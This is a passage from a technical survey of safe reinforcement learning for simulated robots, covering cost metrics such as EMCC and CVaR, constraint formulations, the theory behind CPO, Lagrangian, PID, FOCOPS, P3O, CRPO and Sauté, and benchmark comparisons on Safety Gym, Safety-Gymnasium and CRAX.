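In some CRAX tasks, the cost depends on how severe the violation is. When the humanoid has to crouch under a low ceiling, for example, the cost grows with how far it exceeds the maximum height. A cost limit of 25 in such a task no longer means 25 unsafe steps, and the same limit can be strict in one task and lenient in another.

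Duration is a separate matter. Eckel and colleagues argued that one long violation is usually worse than several brief ones, and proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to tell them apart. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. In each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates, keep the highest of these values.
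3. Average the results over many batches.

In symbols, with *D* for a batch and τ for an episode in it:

EMCC = E[ max over τ in D of (longest series in τ / length of τ) ]

Suppose the steady policy crosses five hazards per episode and spends five steps in each, while the erratic policy gets stuck in one hazard for 250 steps. With batches of ten episodes, their EMCC scores are 0.005 and 0.25. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and averaged only the worst 10 per cent of batches.

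Episodic cost can be misleading in tasks that end when the robot falls, and dividing by episode length corrects this. A one-legged Hopper that breaks the speed limit for 20 steps and then falls has an episodic cost of 20, which is within the cost limit even though the robot was unsafe at every step. Eckel and colleagues found such a case early in training. A Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which bounds how far each update can change the policy, had lower episodic costs than another algorithm but much shorter episodes. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

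EMCC and the cost rate can rank algorithms in opposite orders. In the Circle task with the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than SAC-Lagrangian (0.17 versus 0.33) but a higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 versus 0.21). Eckel and colleagues concluded that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely.

That conclusion is doubtful because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch in this task and SAC-Lagrangian collected only one. The highest of 20 values tends to exceed a single value even when two robots behave alike. SAC-Lagrangian's final policies also had an average cost of 182, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian, both above the limit of 25.

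A low EMCC can result from ignoring the constraint. In a simple two-dimensional task that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region by the shortest path. Its EMCC in the later stages was among the lowest, although its final policies broke the cost limit. The researchers therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Whether short violations are milder also depends on the hazard. A robot that bumps into ten people for one step each has a lower EMCC than one that leans against a wall for ten steps, although it may do more harm.

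### Rare disasters

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst episodes of finished policies are. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, sorted the episodes by cost and averaged the ten most costly:

CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is at most *d*. The steady policy has a CVaR of 25 and the erratic one a CVaR of 250. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, so 250 is the highest CVaR possible for a policy with a mean cost of 25.

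Some trained policies incur most of their cost in a small share of episodes. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, constrained policy optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR, the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes, of 139. Those episodes therefore contributed 13.9 of the 19, or almost three quarters of all cost. On the easier Push task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

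Despite these examples, the mean and the tail often lead to the same verdict. In Tetteh and Fleming's first comparison, eight of the nine pairings of an algorithm with a navigation task had a mean cost above 25, so those policies would have failed the ordinary test on the mean alone. In their velocity tasks, every algorithm with a mean cost below 25 also had an average CVaR below 25, although single training runs sometimes exceeded that limit. This may be because a velocity task poses the same problem in every episode, while a navigation task occasionally gives the robot a very difficult layout.

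A hundred test episodes are also too few to find rare failures. If a policy fails disastrously in one episode in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results from 10,000 test episodes for each method, 1,000 for each of ten trained policies. If all ten policies had that same failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 10,000. The paper reports the share of episodes in which every state met every constraint and the largest violation in any episode, so even one disaster would show in the results.

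Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) argued in *SteinGate* that algorithms should respond to the tail of the cost distribution during training, because a limit on the average lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe episodes. Their algorithm compares the distribution of recent episodic costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. It improves the reward while the two are close enough, and otherwise works only on reducing cost.

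They scored algorithms by tail feasibility, the share of episodes within the cost limit during the last 20 per cent of training, and by feasible return, the average return in those episodes alone. The erratic policy would have a tail feasibility of 0.9. Feasible return can make an unsafe algorithm look good because it leaves out the episodes that exceed the limit. CPO had the highest feasible return on the easier Goal task with the Point robot, although only 26 per cent of its episodes met the limit.

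Tail feasibility does not measure how bad the worst episodes are. SteinGate itself uses the clipped cost min(C / d, 1), so episodes with costs of 26 and 250 both count as 1. Chemingui and colleagues chose this because they consider the size of the excess secondary once a robot has exceeded the limit. CVaR does count the size, so the two approaches can rank unsafe policies differently.

### Stricter constraints

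Researchers can change the constraint that the algorithm has to satisfy instead of measuring the tail after training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven versions of the constraint and the mathematical relations between them. The table applies four of these and two limits on the tail to the steady and erratic policies. *C* is the episodic cost, and the probability limits of 5 and 10 per cent are examples.

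| Constraint | Condition | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Average of the worst tenth | CVaR₀.₁ ≤ 25 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Chance of a high total | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Almost-sure total | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Chance of any unsafe step | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.1 | Breaks it | Meets it |
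| Almost-sure at every step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for all t | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The steady policy is better when the constraint limits the total, and the erratic policy is better when it limits the chance of any violation. If the hazard is a patch of radiation with a tolerable dose, the steady robot is safer. If one step into the hazard can kill somebody, the erratic robot is safer, because it enters the hazard in one episode out of ten, while the steady robot enters it in every episode.

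A limit on expected cost can guarantee a low chance of any violation, but only if it is very small. The two quantities are linked by an inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

A cost limit of 0.1 therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 10 per cent. With the usual limit of 25, the inequality is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. A low probability of violation also does not guarantee a low expected count, since the erratic policy has a 10 per cent chance of a violation and an expected count of 25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost function can enforce a probabilistic constraint but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

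Under an almost-sure limit on the total, the robot starts each episode with an allowance of 25. Each unsafe step uses up one unit, and once the allowance is gone, the robot must avoid unsafe steps for the rest of the episode. Wachi and colleagues use this idea to turn a limit on the total into a limit at every step.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares almost-sure and expected limits on damage in a small example. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or right, which brings neither and prevents further damage. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under an expected limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward, but its damage exceeds 10 with probability (5/6)¹¹, or about 13 per cent.

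Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter constraints usually reduce reward in harder tasks. Some constraints cannot be met at all. Tomilin and colleagues note that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can rule out perfect safety for self-driving cars, whereas nuclear reactors tolerate no margin for error. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems whose constraint must hold with certainty even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as applications of the version that applies the constraint at every step. According to Wachi and colleagues, however, the algorithms in widely used software libraries mostly address expected or almost-sure limits on total cost.

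### Who decides what counts as a cost

One objection to constraints is that they only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Changing the constraint does not answer this objection. At level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task, hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost, so a policy could knock it about in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. The designers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but an engineer who left it out by mistake would see the same score and get no warning.

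Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from human data, and that learned costs should transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested both claims in simulation, using a method that infers a constraint from expert behaviour. The researchers learned a constraint with the Ant, then applied it to a Point robot with a different reward, for running in a circle, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Agents trained under this constraint reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two comparison methods transferred poorly, apparently because they ruled out so many states and actions that the agents earned less reward than an agent trained for reward alone.

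Overly broad constraints are a natural risk of learning from demonstrations. If an expert never enters a certain area, the area may be dangerous, or the expert may simply have had no reason to go there. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) tries to separate these cases by splitting the reward that explains the expert's behaviour into two parts:

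r = r_task + r_constraint

The second part is meant to be independent of the task, so that a robot can reuse it with new goals and objects. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the method assumes the two parts add up. An expert's harmless habits could also end up in the second part, and the robot would then treat them as safety rules.

Some safety constraints transfer between robots less easily than the rule against hitting people. In CRAX, the speed limit at the easiest level is 0.74 metres per second for the Hopper and 2.62 for the Ant, so learning the Ant's limit would not help an algorithm with the Hopper. A limit on impact energy might transfer better, since it is based on the harm rather than on the particular robot.

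A newer approach takes safety signals from a model trained on images and text. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added such signals to a Lagrangian method in a driving simulator, alongside the simulator's own cost. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent on the hardest level, but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent on the easiest. Part of the drop on the hardest level may have come from cars that hardly drove, as 28.6 per cent of episodes there had zero cost and very little return with the added signals, compared with 5.2 per cent without them.

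## What theory promises about the algorithms

The algorithms that researchers compare on these tasks limit cost during training in different ways, and their designers have proved different results about them. In 2026 Tomilin and colleagues still used six designs from 2019 to 2022 as baselines: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS, CRPO, P3O and Sauté. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm from Achiam and colleagues, has a bound on the cost of every policy it produces during training. FOCOPS and P3O are both attempts to simplify CPO.

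### How CPO updates a policy

To choose a safe update, an algorithm needs the expected cost of a policy that the robot has not yet run. CPO estimates this cost from data that the current policy, π_k, has already produced. The starting point is an exact identity:

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, which is the advantage *A* from the policy gradient, calculated for cost instead of return. The average runs over the states and actions of the new policy π. Nobody knows these states before π has run, so CPO averages over the states that π_k visited. The result is a surrogate, an estimate that is accurate as long as the two policies behave similarly. CPO estimates the return in the same way and then poses this problem:

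maximise the surrogate return

subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The last condition is the trust region, which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies to δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If a policy draws a single torque from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this lets the mean move by 0.14 standard deviations per update.

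With a neural network, the problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO therefore treats return and cost as linear functions of the parameter change x = θ − θ_k, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here *g* is the gradient of the surrogate return, *b* is the gradient of the surrogate cost, and *c* = J_C(π_k) − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it. When some points in the ellipsoid meet the limit, the best of them has the form

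x = (1/λ) H⁻¹ (g − νb)

where ν is the weight on cost relative to reward and λ sets the length of the step. CPO calculates both numbers from scratch at every update. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the safe side of the plane, ν is 0 and the update ignores cost.

If the whole ellipsoid lies on the unsafe side, no update within reach meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region allows:

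x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b

Suppose the current cost is 27, the limit is 25, and a step inside the trust region can lower the estimated cost by at most 3. CPO can then meet the limit and use the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the largest possible reduction is only 1.5, CPO takes the recovery step, which lowers the estimated cost to 25.5.

These formulas require inverting a very large matrix, *H*. Even the small network that controlled the Ant in Circle had about 4,500 parameters, so *H* had about 20 million entries. CPO avoids the inversion by approximating H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in steps that each take little computation.

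Because of these approximations, the proposed update may violate the original constraints. A backtracking line search checks the surrogate cost and the KL divergence on the collected batch and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check reuses the old policy's data, so it cannot detect unsafe states that only the new policy would reach.

In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by applying the limit to the sum of the cost and the learned danger estimate from Ant-Circle. Ray and colleagues left this estimate out when they ran CPO on Safety Gym.

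### The bound on CPO's violations

Achiam and colleagues proved that if the new policy solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the linear and quadratic approximations, its cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε concerns the state in which the two policies differ most in their consequences for cost. If the new policy chooses one action there and the old policy chooses all later ones, the expected future cost changes by ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trust region of 0.01 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is

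√0.02 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

Under the same discount, a cost of 0 or 1 per step can total at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A robot that is unsafe at every step would therefore satisfy the bound by a wide margin. The margin is even wider with the discount factor of 0.995 used in the 2017 experiments, where the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the highest possible cost is 200. An ε of 1 is not especially pessimistic either, since ε can be many times larger if one wrong action can leave a robot stuck in a hazard.

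The bound is informative when the horizon is short. With the same δ and ε, the permitted excess drops below the highest possible cost once the discount factor is under about 0.88. Costs more than about eight steps ahead then count for little, and eight steps in the Ant environment last 0.4 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound becomes informative if ε is below about 0.07, which means that no single change of action has much effect on cost.

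Smaller updates also reduce the excess, but only in proportion to the square root of δ. An excess of 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than the value in use. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with a full guarantee, which adds the worst-case error to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. If the first policy is safe, every later one is safe too, and the return never falls. The steps of this update would be too small in practice, so they replaced it with a trust region.

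CPO can behave safely despite its loose bound, as it did in the two Point tasks of 2017, where its cost stayed almost exactly at the limit. That result is an experimental finding, since the theorem would have allowed much larger violations. The theorem does establish that violations vanish as updates shrink, and that they do not accumulate from one update to the next as long as each update solves its optimization problem.

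### PPO-Lagrangian

A Lagrangian method keeps the weight on cost, ν, from one update to the next and adjusts it. PPO-Lagrangian looks for a solution to

maximise over π, minimise over ν ≥ 0: J(π) − ν × (J_C(π) − d)

by alternating between two updates. One changes the weight, which mathematicians call the Lagrange multiplier:

ν ← max(0, ν + K × (J_C − d))

The other uses PPO to train the policy to maximize reward minus ν times cost. PPO does not need the matrix *H* or its inverse. In its usual form, it divides the new probability of each action by the old one and clips the ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that larger changes do not improve the objective further.

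Suppose the weight ν is 0.5, the cost limit is 25, and the latest batch had an average cost of 65. With K = 0.01, the rate Achiam and colleagues chose for their Lagrangian baseline, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.9. An action that brings 1 extra unit of reward and 1.5 extra units of cost had a net value of 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 under the old weight and has a net value of 1 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35 under the new one. The previous policy update made this action more likely, but the next one will make it less likely.

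Under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to the best policy within the cost limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Training can therefore produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, and the convergence result does not bound their cost.

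### Why the cost oscillates, and the PID version

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling. The table continues the example above with invented costs. The last column includes a correction proportional to the current violation.

| Average cost of the batch | ν from the running total | ν with a proportional term |
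|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 45 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When the running total alone sets the penalty, the penalty is heavier at a cost of 15 than it was at 65. It keeps pushing the cost down until ν has fallen far enough to make risky behaviour worthwhile again. The cost then climbs back over the limit before ν has risen enough to stop it. Stooke and colleagues observed such cycles when they trained the four-legged Doggo to press buttons, with the multiplier lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

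Control engineers know this problem from thermostats and other regulators, where a correction based only on accumulated error is called integral control. A common remedy is to add a proportional and a derivative term, which gives PID control. PID-Lagrangian sets

ν = max(0, K_P × (J_C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

where *I* is the running total of J_C − d, never allowed below 0. The proportional term starts to fall as soon as the cost does. In the table, where K_P and K_I are both 0.01, it makes the penalty heaviest while the violation is large and lets it ease off earlier.

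The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost goes from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the running total of cost minus limit shrinks, and the ordinary method relaxes its penalty. With K_D = 0.02, the derivative term adds 0.2 to the penalty. It acts only on increases, so it never resists a fall in cost.

Stooke and colleagues support this design with equations like those for a weight on a spring, in which the proportional term adds friction and never removes it. However, they derived the equations for a simpler problem, where the constraint must hold with equality and the gradients are exact, and left a more rigorous analysis to later work. In their experiments, the extra terms reduced the oscillations.

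Researchers are still working on the delay in the multiplier. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an extra weight on cost that grows with the violation and is larger where changes to the parameters have little effect on cost. The weight applies only while the policy exceeds the limit, so it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

### FOCOPS, P3O, CRPO and Sauté

Zhang and colleagues designed FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space) to avoid most of CPO's approximations. The algorithm first works out the best new policy without asking whether a neural network can represent it:

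π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) × exp( (A(s, a) − ν A_C(s, a)) / λ )

With λ = 1.5 and ν = 1, an action with an advantage of 3 and no extra cost has its weight multiplied by e², or about 7.4, but if its cost advantage is also 3, the factor is 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π*. When the current policy is within the limit, π* satisfies the same bound as CPO, with the same excess of 1,400 in the example above, but the bound does not cover the network that imitates it. The theorem also requires values of λ and ν that are impractical to compute. The implementation instead keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν much as a Lagrangian method does.

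P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) turns the constrained problem into a single loss. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, apart from clipping and scaling, as

loss = −surrogate return + κ × max(0, surrogate cost − d)

This loss penalises only cost above the limit, whereas the fixed penalty in the Ant-Circle experiment applied to all cost. Zhang, Shen and colleagues proved that the loss has the same solutions as the constrained problem if the penalty weight κ is above some finite value. For example, to maximise *x* subject to x ≤ 1, one can minimise −x + κ × max(0, x − 1), whose minimum is at exactly x = 1 for any κ above 1. A squared penalty, κ(x − 1)², would put the minimum at 1 + 1/(2κ), which is always over the limit. The smallest sufficient κ depends on a multiplier that nobody knows in advance.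 Choosing a huge κ does not solve this, because a second theorem shows that the worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to κ√δ. In practice, the designers either raise κ step by step up to a maximum or keep κ fixed and rescale the advantages.

*CRPO* (2020) presents an algorithm without a multiplier. Each update increases reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise reduces cost. With natural policy gradient updates, both the shortfall in return and the constraint violation shrink at least as fast as 1/√T over T updates. This result concerns the best policy overall, whereas CPO's bound concerns one update at a time. Making the guaranteed error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many updates, and whether the error is small after a realistic amount of training depends on the constant multiplying 1/√T.

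*Saute RL* (2022) introduced Sauté, a method that aims for an almost-sure limit on total cost. It adds the episode's remaining cost allowance to the robot's observation and replaces the reward with a penalty once the allowance is gone. A policy can therefore take risks while the allowance is full and become careful as it runs out. With an infinite penalty, the best policy for this modified task would never exceed the allowance, provided that some policy can stay within it. In practice, training uses a finite penalty and may not find the best policy. On a Goal task with the Car robot, at least 99 per cent of the training episodes had no cost, but the mean cost was 0.22, so the rest must have averaged at least 22.

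### From the theorem to the program

Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of *H*. FOCOPS removes the last two. Sampling error affects every algorithm described here, because each estimates cost from a limited batch. Ray and colleagues updated their Point and Car policies after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Suppose each episode of the erratic policy from the previous section has a one in ten chance of disaster. Its average cost over 30 episodes then has a standard error of about 14, and 4 per cent of batches contain no disaster. After such a batch, PPO-Lagrangian lowers the penalty and CRPO tries to increase reward.

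Learned value functions introduce further errors. The theorems use exact advantages, but the programs estimate them using neural networks that predict future reward and cost. Achiam and colleagues had to tune a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much the cost advantages depend on costs observed later in the episode rather than on the network's predictions. At a value of 1, CPO substantially overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 for these robots after trying three values, since the theory provides no way to choose the parameter.

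CPO's full guarantee and the FOCOPS theorem also assume that the current policy is already safe, but random policies often are not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Swimmer started above its speed-related cost limit, and in those of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, the navigation robot started above its hazard limit. Both robots later came within their limits. The P3O paper describes its method's ability to start from any policy as an advantage, but its theorem does not bound the cost incurred before the policy becomes safe.

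CPO's bound also applies to discounted cost, while benchmarks report undiscounted totals. At a discount factor of 0.99, 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode have a discounted cost of about 2.5. A robot that stays safe for 500 steps and then spends the remaining 500 in a hazard has a discounted cost of only 0.65, so it would meet a discounted limit of 2.5 despite an undiscounted cost of 500.

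Recent theory has similar gaps. The convergence proof for CSPO assumes smooth functions, bounded gradients and the existence of a policy strictly inside the limit. The program, however, optimises PPO's clipped objective, which has kinks, and also clips and smooths the extra weights. The proof guarantees that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring almost no improvement, but much better policies may exist elsewhere. The number of iterations in the guarantee grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε here is the tolerated error, so halving the error requires 64 times as many iterations.

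The theorems therefore cannot establish whether a given program will meet a cost limit of 25 on a given task, and only experiments can show how much approximation errors matter. When Ray and colleagues ran CPO, it exceeded the limit on nearly all Safety Gym tasks, which they attributed to such errors.

Every theorem above compares policies in a single environment with fixed physics. The identity at the start of CPO's derivation, for example, holds only if the old and new policies control the same robot on the same floor. Changing the friction or the robot's mass can change every policy's expected cost, and CPO's bound has no term for this. Benchmarks have the same limit, because they usually test a policy under the physics it trained on. A policy with an average cost of 24 in MuJoCo could have a cost of 0 or 1,000 on a more slippery floor without contradicting the theorem or the score.

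## Comparisons of algorithms on the tasks

Since 2017, researchers have published four main comparisons of constrained algorithms on MuJoCo tasks. Their conclusions about individual algorithms, particularly CPO, have changed from one comparison to the next.

### CPO and a Lagrangian method in 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on Circle with the point robot, the Ant and the humanoid, and on Gather with the point robot and the Ant. They compared it with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region and line search, so that the two algorithms differed mainly in how they set the weight on cost. They also ran TRPO, which ignores cost, to check that it would exceed the limits.

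CPO kept its cost close to the limit on all five tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In Ant-Circle it stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The weight on cost needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the algorithm could adjust its own weight, and the cost rose sharply. On the Point tasks, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the weight at 1,000 instead of 0. This kept the robot within the limit but could reduce the return substantially.

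Some of CPO's success came from the learned danger estimate, which both algorithms added to the cost on every task except Gather with the point robot. The published curves include this estimate, so the true cost was lower than they show. When Achiam and colleagues removed the estimate in a separate test, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

The Lagrangian method might have performed better with more tuning. Its behaviour depends on how quickly the penalty weight changes, and Achiam and colleagues tried only two rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and chose the faster. They pointed out that CPO has no such rate to tune, which is an advantage.

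### The reversal on Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym and got the opposite result. Joshua Achiam, first author on the CPO paper, was also one of the two lead authors on this one, so the team had little reason to put CPO at a disadvantage. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds each and all values relative to PPO.

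| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The amount by which CPO's final policies exceeded the limit was 59 per cent of the amount for PPO, compared with 2 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian, but under the Safety Gym rules, meeting the limit takes priority over reward.

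The results also depended heavily on the robot:

| Robot | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

With the four-legged Doggo robot, CPO was slightly less safe than PPO and obtained about half the reward. TRPO-Lagrangian met or nearly met the safety limit but made almost no progress on the tasks. PPO could train Doggo to walk to its goals, and the Lagrangian methods could train the simpler robots to avoid hazards, but none of the constrained algorithms could train Doggo to reach its goals while avoiding hazards.

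Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and also inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also omitted the danger estimate, but this probably cannot explain the whole reversal, since CPO had nearly met its limits without it in 2017. The extra margin it provides might have mattered more on harder tasks, however.

CPO also had fewer episodes from which to estimate cost on Safety Gym, where each batch held 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo. For the 2017 experiments, dividing the batch sizes by the episode lengths gives about 3,300 episodes per update for Gather with the point robot, at least 770 for Circle with the same robot, 200 for the Ant and 50 for the humanoid. Because CPO sets its weight from the latest batch alone, a misleading batch may affect it more than it would a Lagrangian method. But small batches cannot be the main problem with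 Doggo, where CPO did worst despite having twice as many episodes per update as with the other Safety Gym robots. Ray and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so the cause of the reversal remains uncertain.

### Safety-Gymnasium in 2023

Ji and colleagues compared PPO with eight safe algorithms on 40 navigation environments and six velocity tasks. The eight were CPO, FOCOPS, PCPO, CUP and four Lagrangian methods (RCPO and the PPO, TRPO and PID versions). PCPO and CUP first update the policy and then project it back towards the set of safe policies.

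The table shows how many times each algorithm's final average cost exceeded the limit of 25. The navigation columns cover the 20 environments at the easier level.

| Algorithm | Navigation: over the limit | Navigation: highest cost, as a multiple of the limit | Velocity: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 of 20 | 2.56 | 1 of 6 |
| CUP | 9 of 20 | 5.50 | 0 of 6 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 11 of 20 | 2.87 | 0 of 6 |
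| PCPO | 11 of 20 | 2.87 | 0 of 6 |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 4.01 | 0 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 20 | 2.77 | 2 of 6 |
| RCPO | 13 of 20 | 3.11 | 0 of 6 |
| FOCOPS | 13 of 20 | 4.49 | 1 of 6 |

CPO no longer looks much worse than TRPO-Lagrangian. Both exceeded the cost limit in 12 navigation environments, where the average cost was 1.32 times the limit for CPO and 1.23 times for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two. The 2019 result is therefore not enough to show that CPO is generally less safe than Lagrangian methods.

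#### The velocity results

Ji and colleagues state that all the safe algorithms kept their average episodic cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, but their results include four exceptions among the 48 algorithm-robot pairs. The largest was TRPO-Lagrangian with the Humanoid, which exceeded the speed limit on about 60 steps per episode, 2.38 times the cost limit. The others were FOCOPS with the Swimmer (a cost of 32.6), PPO-Lagrangian with the Swimmer (27.7), and TRPO-Lagrangian with the HalfCheetah (25.2). The last cost is too close to the limit to mean much, since the scores come from only ten evaluation runs.

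The statement is true if one first averages the costs over all six robots. TRPO-Lagrangian then passes narrowly, with an average of 24.4, because its low cost with the Ant offsets its high cost with the Humanoid. This average is of little use for deciding whether to run the Humanoid.

The algorithms did far better on the velocity tasks than on navigation, where 87 of 160 algorithm-task pairings exceeded the cost limit. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98 per cent and its reward by 45 per cent. Much of the lost reward was unavoidable because the speed limits are far below the speed of an unconstrained robot.

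Returns on some velocity tasks were also close together. On the Ant task, seven of the eight safe algorithms earned 51 to 55 per cent of PPO's return, and on the Humanoid task all eight earned 64 to 73 per cent. Returns differed more on the Swimmer and Walker2d tasks. The Ant returns were probably close because the algorithms had almost reached the best possible return of roughly 3,600. CUP, the best of the eight, earned 3,297, so a new algorithm could improve on it by only about 9 per cent. The Ant velocity task can therefore be used to identify bad algorithms, but it is hardly any use for ranking good ones.

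#### The navigation results

The differences were much larger on navigation tasks. On the easier level of the Racecar goal-reaching task, TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit and had a return 19 per cent higher than PPO's, while PID-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit and had a negative return. Ji and colleagues link the greater instability on navigation tasks to the randomness of those tasks.

A low cost can also mean that the robot has not learned the task. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in 14 environments, the most of any algorithm in the table, but in six of those its return was less than a tenth of PPO's. The clearest case is the harder Goal task with Doggo, where PPO had a return of 42 and none of the eight safe algorithms reached 0.3. Seven of the eight had a cost of exactly zero. Their policies are perfectly safe by the usual definition, but they give no evidence that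 the algorithms can keep a robot safe while it does the task.

### CRAX in 2026

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for 24 cases in total. The methods were PPO with a fixed penalty on cost and the six baselines from the previous section. A method won a case if it had the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. They also included PPO as a reference, and it was eligible to win.

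The right-hand columns of the table show what happens if the same results are judged against a slightly looser limit of 28.

| Method | Wins | Safe | Wins with a limit of 28 | Safe with a limit of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 7 | 22 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 6 | 23 of 24 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 of 24 (58%) | 5 | 21 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 1 | 24 of 24 |
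| PPO | 2 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 2 | 3 of 24 |
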